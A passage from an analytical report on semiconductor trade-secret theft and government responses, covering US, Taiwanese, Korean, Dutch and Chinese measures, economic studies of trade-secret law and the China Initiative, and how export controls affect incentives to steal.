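Theft does appear in the limits on grant recipients. A recipient may not significantly expand chip production in China or certain other countries for ten years, with exceptions for older chips. It must repay the money if it knowingly carries out joint research or licensing on sensitive technology with a "foreign entity of concern". That phrase covers, among others, firms that the Chinese government controls and foreign firms that the US attorney general says took part in conduct that led to a conviction under the Economic Espionage Act.

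Taken literally, the last part of the definition could include UMC, which pleaded guilty in 2020. Yet Intel, the biggest recipient of grants, announced in 2024 that it would develop a manufacturing process with UMC. Either officials read the definition more narrowly or they do not regard that technology as sensitive.

The CHIPS and Science Act's limits on subsidised companies mainly restrict deals that both sides want. When an American company licenses its process to a Chinese partner, the know-how reaches China without any theft. Congress wanted to keep the subsidised factories, and what engineers learned in them, in the United States, and preventing theft is only part of that. The act's rules on federally funded research address theft more directly, by barring researchers who join foreign talent programmes that reward them for passing on technology without permission.

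### Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands

Taiwan's 2022 amendments to its National Security Act respond to theft more directly than any American trade measure. The government said Chinese companies were luring away engineers and stealing critical technology. The act now has two offences for core technologies. Stealing a secret for a foreign country, China or a hostile force carries five to 12 years in prison. Stealing one to use it outside Taiwan carries three to ten years, and prosecutors do not have to show a link to any government. The second offence therefore avoids the difficulty of proving such a link, which defeated the American espionage charges against Ding. It also suits a case like Tokyo Electron's, where the company that stood to gain was private and Japanese.

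The act's heavier sentences apply only to designated technologies. Taiwan published the first list of them in December 2023, with 22 entries that covered defence, space and agriculture as well as chips. A companion law requires people who work on core technologies with substantial government funding to get permission before they travel to China.

South Korea has protected designated "national core technologies", including advanced DRAM, since 2007. The law also restricts the companies that own them. A company needs government approval to export state-funded core technology, and must at least notify the government before exporting other core technology. Similar rules apply to foreign takeovers of these companies. Amendments in force since July 2025 raised the maximum fine for leaking core technology abroad from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (about $4.7 million). Prosecutors now have to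 prove only that the accused knew the technology would be used abroad, not that this was their purpose.

A higher fine would do little to deter someone whom a competitor is paying millions of dollars. The change on intent could matter a good deal, though, because engineers can always say they took the files for reference.

A government that fears losing know-how may intervene in a company even when it has no theft to prosecute, as the Dutch government did at Nexperia. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips such as transistors and diodes in enormous numbers. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used in this way before, to take the power to block or reverse the firm's decisions. The ministry cited serious governance failings and a threat to the survival of crucial technological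 knowledge in Europe. An Amsterdam court separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

China responded by stopping exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in its Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries ran short. The minister suspended the order on 19 November. Wingtech called the intervention unjustified.

Dutch ministers wanted to keep the capability in Europe. A trade-secret law would not have helped them, because the company that held the secrets had a Chinese owner, as BelGaN did.

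### China's account

China has consistently rejected the accusations. In 2018 the government argued that technology had reached China through voluntary contracts from which foreign companies profited. When the United States added Jinhua to its Entity List, the commerce ministry objected to the abuse of export controls and to what it called a "generalized concept of national security", according to TechNode's *China’s Commerce ministry condemns U.S. for adding Fujian Jinhua into ‘Entity List’* (2018). After the sanctions on MiraclePlus, the ministry expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes its claim that China's progress in AI comes from basic research and steady investment and has "nothing to do with" stolen secrets.

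Some of this is fair. Jinhua lost its business to an export ban and then won its criminal case. The judge in Ding's case found no intent to benefit China's government, although the Justice Department is appealing. A blanket denial is harder to accept, because Korean courts have convicted former Samsung staff over leaks to CXMT, and an American court convicted Hao Zhang, who had partnered with a Chinese state university, of economic espionage.

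China's leaders describe their chip policy as self-reliance, and the 2021 five-year plan made technological self-reliance a foundation of national development. Beijing sees the plans that USTR counts as an ordinary attempt to catch up, and American export bans as proof that depending on foreign suppliers is dangerous. Jinhua's fate is a good argument for that view. A government can pursue self-reliance without theft, by building laboratories, but ambitious targets and generous funding make an engineer with a stolen process recipe more valuable.

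Beijing has begun to restrict information about its own chips. On 9 October 2025 it put 14 foreign organisations on its "unreliable entity list", which bars them from trade and investment in China. *China sanctions US defence firms, chip data provider in latest curbs*, by Ji and Ma, reports that most were American but one was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and describes what is inside. TechInsights had published studies of Huawei's processors, including evidence of foreign parts in its AI accelerators.

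The order also forbids people and organisations in China to share data with the listed firms. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2025), a law firm newsletter, interprets this as an attempt to tighten control over access to technical expertise. China announced new limits on rare-earth exports the same day, before a planned meeting between the two presidents, and an economist quoted by Ji and Ma thought the move could be a way to gain leverage. TechInsights studies chips that anyone can buy, so its listing is not a response to theft.

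In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and that the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Like South Korea's law, the proposal would apply to the owners of technology as well as to those who take it without permission. Such controls would be less useful to a country that mainly wanted to copy others' technology.

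### Cause or justification

Theft clearly caused some of these measures. PAIPA would have no purpose without it. After engineers carried secrets to competitors, Taiwan and South Korea rewrote criminal laws to add penalties for that conduct.

Theft seems to have been more of a supporting argument for the American tariffs. USTR set the size of the 2018 tariffs using an estimate that excluded hacking. Its 2025 case against state planning mentioned stolen intellectual property once and would stand without that mention. The CHIPS Act would have had the same supporters even if no foreign company had ever stolen American files, because the chip factories would still have been in Taiwan.

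Jinhua is the hardest case to classify. The Commerce Department's official reason for listing it was that its subsidised DRAM plant threatened American suppliers. But the department did not list CXMT, which was building a plant at the same time with the same national mission and a similar amount of public money. The obvious difference was that Micron and the prosecutors had accused Jinhua of theft. Officials probably wanted to stop Jinhua because of the threat to the market, and chose it over CXMT because of the accusation.

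An accusation of theft does not always lead to a listing, however. In December 2024 the department added about 140 companies and organisations, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. It left out CXMT, although Korean prosecutors had charged a former Samsung manager over leaks to the company almost a year earlier. CXMT may have been left out because the victim was Korean. Companies can also lose access to American machines without being accused of theft. The controls of October 2022 stopped sales of advanced chip-making equipment to any Chinese factory making DRAM beyond a certain density, and the stated reasons were military.

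These documents are imperfect evidence of motive, because officials write them to survive a legal challenge, and a subsidy that China has published is much easier to prove than a hack that it denies. Section 301 also covers only the conduct of governments, so USTR cannot use a theft by an engineer who wanted a better job unless it can tie the theft to state policy. The Ding and Jinhua trials suggest how difficult that would have been. Theft may therefore have mattered more to politicians than this wording suggests. President Trump cited the highest valuation of Micron's secrets at the United Nations, and Navarro cited hundreds of billions of dollars when defending a tariff whose official basis was $50 billion.

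The 2025 tariff, the CHIPS Act and the equipment controls can be explained by China's production targets and subsidies, Taiwan's dominance of advanced manufacturing and the American wish to slow China's military, all of which would remain if the thefts stopped. Theft was a real grievance for the companies concerned, and it made such policies easier to defend in public by turning a contest over market share into a matter of right and wrong.

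Few of the measures give those companies anything directly. Tariff revenue goes to the US Treasury, and property frozen under PAIPA does not go to the victim. Micron gained more from Jinhua's listing than Google did from the sanctions on Zhisuan, because the listing removed a future competitor, whereas Zhisuan had never been one.

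## Studies of whether protection restores the incentive

If theft discourages research, making theft harder should encourage it. Economists have looked for this effect after changes in trade-secret law and have measured some consequences of prosecutions and export controls. None of their studies covers chip makers alone, so we have to judge how far each result applies to the chip industry.

### What stronger trade-secret laws did

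American states adopted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that defines trade secrets and sets remedies for their theft, at different times from 1981 onward. Png (*Law and Innovation*, 2017) scored how much legal protection each state gave and compared companies' research spending from 1979 to 1998. After states adopted the act, the average company in computers and office equipment spent 3.1% more on research, and the average drug company 3.2% more. Png found no significant change among makers of industrial machinery or of soaps and cleaners.

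The industry codes of the time grouped chips with other electronic components and most chip-making machines with industrial machinery. Computer makers are probably the better guide to chip designers. If American chip companies responded as computer makers did, they would spend 3.1% more on research, or about $2.4 billion a year on top of the $76.8 billion they now spend. But Png measured the effect of moving from weak to stronger protection. Nearly every state now has the act, so a further law would probably add less.

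Congress passed another law in 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets victims sue in federal court. *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets* (Hussinger, 2026) examined the annual reports of 7,590 listed American companies from 2011 to 2023. More companies mentioned trade secrets for the first time after the act, and the rise was steepest in research-heavy manufacturing. However, companies can mention trade secrets without doing more research, and Hussinger did not test whether research spending rose. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), companies filed a record 1,500 or more trade-secret cases in federal courts in 2025. That could mean that theft has increased, or only that suing has become easier.

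### Limits on changing jobs

Some American courts go further and stop people from joining a competitor even when they have taken nothing, on the theory that the new job would inevitably lead them to disclose the old employer's secrets. In the best-known case, a court in Illinois barred a PepsiCo sports-drinks manager in December 1994 from starting work at Quaker until the following May, although the manager had never signed a non-compete agreement.

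*Trade secrets and innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) tested the effect of this "inevitable disclosure" doctrine using the patents of 353,889 American inventors between 1976 and 2003. The study weighted each inventor's patents by how often later patents cited them. After a state's courts accepted the doctrine, the weighted count fell by 4% to 6% over the next two to four years, compared with inventors elsewhere. In a comparison of Illinois with seven other Midwestern states, the fall was about 7%.

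They also estimated a fall of roughly 25% for whole states, but that figure deserves little weight. The same calculation shows a similar fall in states whose courts rejected the doctrine, so something other than the doctrine may explain it.

Contigiani and colleagues think inventors made less effort because a good patent could no longer get them an offer from a competitor, or a rise from an employer who feared losing them. In some industries, inventors also shifted towards patents that were useful in a wider range of fields, where the doctrine would not stop them from moving. The researchers found no sign that inventors combined ideas in less original ways.

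Png's result and this one can both be right, because the uniform act punishes people who take secrets, whereas the doctrine also restrains people who have not. When Contigiani and colleagues controlled for Png's index of state law, their estimate barely changed, which suggests the doctrine had its own effect. A company could also spend more on research while each of its inventors tried less hard.

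Another difference is that Png measured research spending, while Contigiani and colleagues counted patents, which fall if companies keep more inventions secret. In a companion paper, *Secrecy and Patents* (2017), Png found that companies had 38.6% fewer patents a year after the uniform act, even though the act seems to have raised research spending. *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (Ganglmair and Reimers, 2024) found that stronger trade-secret laws reduced patenting of processes more than patenting of products. That fits chip makers' preference for keeping process recipes secret.

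Contigiani and colleagues tried to separate real declines from a switch to secrecy by dividing inventions into two groups. Makers of products with few patentable parts, such as drugs, would be reluctant to keep one secret, while makers of products with many, such as electronics, can more easily do so. Citations per patent fell by about 5% in the group with few parts and hardly at all in the group with many. The doctrine therefore seems to have done little harm to the quality of patented inventions in industries like chips. These data would not show any effect on unpatented recipes.

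The doctrine may even encourage companies to invest. According to ScienceBlog's *Your Boss Is Probably Not Losing Sleep Over Your Trade Secrets*, a study in *Labour Economics* found that it raised companies' capital investment by 3.5%, while workers could expect slower pay growth. The extra investment would matter to chip manufacturers, whose main expense is factories and equipment, but slower pay growth could make it harder for a country to attract engineers to its fabs.

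### The Silicon Valley argument

The American chip industry grew up in California, where engineers could easily leave their employers. In 1957 eight of them left William Shockley's company to found Fairchild Semiconductor, and former Fairchild employees later founded Intel. In 1999 the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that California's refusal to enforce non-compete agreements helped Silicon Valley pull ahead of the technology companies around Boston, where courts would enforce such agreements. Ideas spread as people changed jobs, and companies that lost an engineer could hire one from elsewhere.

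The law firm Buchalter (2026) still credits part of California's economic success to this combination of trade-secret protection and free movement of workers. Courts in California and many other states have rejected the inevitable disclosure doctrine, according to Written Description's *Contigiani, Barankay & Hsu on the Innovation Costs of Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* (2018).

Two regions make a small sample, and Silicon Valley also had Stanford University and large military orders. The patent study by Contigiani and colleagues is better evidence because it compares many states, and its result holds without California. But the argument applies poorly to one-way theft, since Samsung is unlikely to recover what it lost by hiring CXMT's engineers.

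Non-compete agreements are also easy to evade abroad, as the case of the former Samsung director at CXMT suggests. A law that punishes taking documents but lets people change jobs fits the American evidence better than a ban on moving. Such a law is also the only measure described here with evidence that it raises research spending in the victim's country, though nobody has shown this for chip makers.

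### Prosecution and the China Initiative

The US Justice Department announced the China Initiative in November 2018, on the same day as the indictment of Jinhua and UMC. According to Kao and Tadepalli, this was the first time the department had focused its national-security resources explicitly on one country. By 2021 it had brought more than 70 cases under the initiative. Some concerned theft, but prosecutors also charged academics with grant fraud or with hiding ties to Chinese institutions, charges that did not require evidence that any technology had been transferred.

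The share of Economic Espionage Act defendants who were of Chinese descent had already risen from 17% in 1997–2008 to 52% in 2009–2015, according to a 2018 study by Andrew Kim that Kao and Tadepalli cite. Theft for China's benefit may have grown, since China was catching up quickly and recruiting foreign experts. Investigators may also have looked harder at people of Chinese descent, or suspected them on weaker evidence. The percentages don't show how much each explanation contributed. Kao and Tadepalli's own finding that China was behind most thefts doesn't settle this either, because many of their cases come from the same prosecutions.

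Several of the academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee in 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. An appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas in 2024. Prosecutors had accused all three of concealing links with China, not of stealing secrets. Kao and Tadepalli also cite an investigation that found 88% of the Initiative's grant-fraud defendants were of Chinese heritage.

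The department ended the Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's National Security Division, said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases but that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful impression of bias. Officials promised a more "threat-driven" approach, the South China Morning Post reports. The department had a practical reason to pursue undisclosed ties, since the FBI warned universities and companies that talent programmes usually involve secret and illegal transfers of technology. On that view, prosecuting a false disclosure could stop a transfer before it happened. The Initiative's chip case had a firmer basis than the academic cases that collapsed, because UMC pleaded guilty.

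### What happened to the scientists

Xie, Lin and colleagues, in *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), used the institutions named on more than 200 million scientific papers to track where scientists of Chinese descent worked. According to a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies China's economy, departures from the United States rose by 75% after the China Initiative began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. In the accompanying survey, 61% of respondents had considered leaving and 45% avoided applying for federal grants.

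*In the aftermath of 'The China Initiative'* (2023), a news report on the same work, says that 72% of the 1,304 respondents felt unsafe and 86% found it harder to recruit the best international students than five years earlier. Scientists who felt threatened were probably more likely to reply. The departures are firmer evidence. At least 1,400 scientists moved from American to Chinese institutions in 2021, according to another South China Morning Post report. But China was also offering higher salaries and better laboratories around that time, and the pandemic disrupted many careers.

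Investigations also seem to have affected the work of those who stayed. *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science*, by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, compared the publications of more than 102,000 American life scientists. Those who had collaborated with scientists in China between 2010 and 2014 became less productive than those who had collaborated with scientists in other countries, especially after adjusting for the quality of their papers. *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors*, by Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024), found that the Initiative also lowered the average quality of affected Chinese researchers' papers and co-authors.

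These studies cover universities and public research, but companies hold the most valuable chip secrets, and they kept hiring Chinese graduates even after a theft. Still, chip companies recruit from universities, and a scientist who leaves can lawfully take knowledge that no prosecutor can recover. China's lithography prototype depended on former ASML engineers, which shows how valuable such people can be. Nobody has linked the Initiative to any engineer on that project.

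There is no good evidence that the prosecutions reduced theft, and so none that they made chip companies more willing to invest. Case counts cannot settle the question because they rise when investigators work harder, even if theft is becoming less common. Prosecution could still protect research by deterring a few very damaging thefts, but a study of averages would probably miss that effect.

### What export controls cost American suppliers

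*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American companies with Chinese customers that the Commerce Department had put on the Entity List or two related lists. It compared them with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China.

In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to their expected return, an average loss of $857 million for each supplier and $130 billion in total. Over the next three years their revenue fell by 8.6%, their operating profit by about a quarter, and their employment by 6.6%. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared the goods would be resold to a listed company. They did not make up for these losses with new customers in the United States or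 in allied countries.

Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* that mutual funds then sold shares in companies that export to China, which could make raising money more expensive for those companies.

None of these outcomes measures research spending. A company that spends a fixed share of its revenue on research would also cut that spending by 8.6%. But the suppliers did not significantly reduce their investment in plant and equipment, so their managers may have seen the loss as temporary and maintained their research spending as well. American chip companies have since spent record sums on research under tighter controls, although demand for AI chips could easily hide a loss of this size.

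Controls could still encourage research if they gave the leader a longer lead. In the earlier worked example, a $10 billion project with a three-year lead gained $2.8 billion. If controls cut the project's income by 8.6%, the lead would have to last about seven months longer to make up the loss. If they cut income by a quarter, as they cut the suppliers' operating profit, it would have to last more than two years longer. Crosignani and colleagues cite a model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman in which broad restrictions on chips can leave the United States better off overall, so the idea is plausible. Nobody has yet measured how much lead time the controls have added.

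There is no evidence of this kind for tariffs either. Economists have mostly studied how tariffs affect prices, trade and jobs. Crosignani and colleagues cite work showing that American imports have moved from China to countries such as Vietnam and Mexico, partly because of political tension. A chip buyer who switches from a Chinese supplier to one in Malaysia does not fund research in the United States.

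### What Chinese companies did in response

The listed Chinese companies replaced their American suppliers mainly with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. They also seem to have bought more from suppliers in other countries, whose revenue rose. ASML, for example, kept selling them lithography machines for years before the Dutch government restricted exports.

This gave Chinese suppliers customers they had struggled to win before, and the income to pay for research. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei, who found that American controls led Chinese companies to innovate more at home to depend less on American technology.

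Spending by individual companies fits this pattern but cannot prove it. Huawei reported spending 101.5 billion yuan on research in 2018, the year before the United States added it to the Entity List, and 179.7 billion yuan in 2024. Research rose from 14% of its revenue to 21%. But those figures also cover research on phones and network equipment, and Huawei's research budget was already growing quickly before the listing. CXMT has also spent heavily on research since the 2022 equipment controls, but as a young company with strong state backing, it would probably have done so anyway.

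### Do controls encourage theft?

Critics of export controls argue that they make stolen technology more valuable. A company that cannot buy a foreign chip will pay more for a domestic one, so whoever can make one, by research or by theft, earns more. Supporters reply that controls also deny thieves the machines they would need to use what they steal.

Both arguments apply to the earlier example of the latecomer, which could develop a process itself for $10 billion or spend $3 billion using stolen documents, and would then sell chips for eight years. Suppose that controls on foreign chips double its yearly income of $1 billion by removing competitors, and that controls on foreign machines halve it by lowering yields and output. The amounts are in billions of dollars, discounted at 10%.

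| Controls in force | Yearly income | Value of own development | Value with stolen documents | Gain from stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | −4.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| On chips only | 2.0 | 0.7 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| On machines only | 0.5 | −7.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| On both | 1.0 | −4.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The last column compares stealing with the best honest choice, which may be to do nothing. Controls on chips alone make the company's own research profitable for the first time, but they also triple the gain from theft. Controls on machines alone make both research and theft unprofitable. The real effect of using both controls depends on which is stronger. The numbers here are invented so that the two controls cancel out.

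Subsidies complicate the supporters' reply, because a government that wants a domestic chip industry could easily cover the $0.3 billion loss in the third row, and China has covered much larger losses. Controls on machines also work only while other countries cooperate, as ASML's sales showed.

Jinhua is the supporters' best example, because any recipe it had was useless once it lost American equipment and engineers. CXMT fits the critics' case better, since it can expect to sell even low-yield HBM3E to Chinese companies that cannot freely buy better memory. Proofpoint's view that controls made China more eager for chip industry information also supports the critics.

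The dates of known thefts are weak evidence on either side. The engineers who took Micron's files, the former ASML staff at XTAL and the hackers who broke into NXP all acted before the broad controls of October 2022, so theft was attractive even without them. Others acted later, including the former TSMC manager whom prosecutors accuse of copying documents for a planned Chinese company. But thefts usually take years to become known, and many that began in 2025 or 2026 are probably still unknown.
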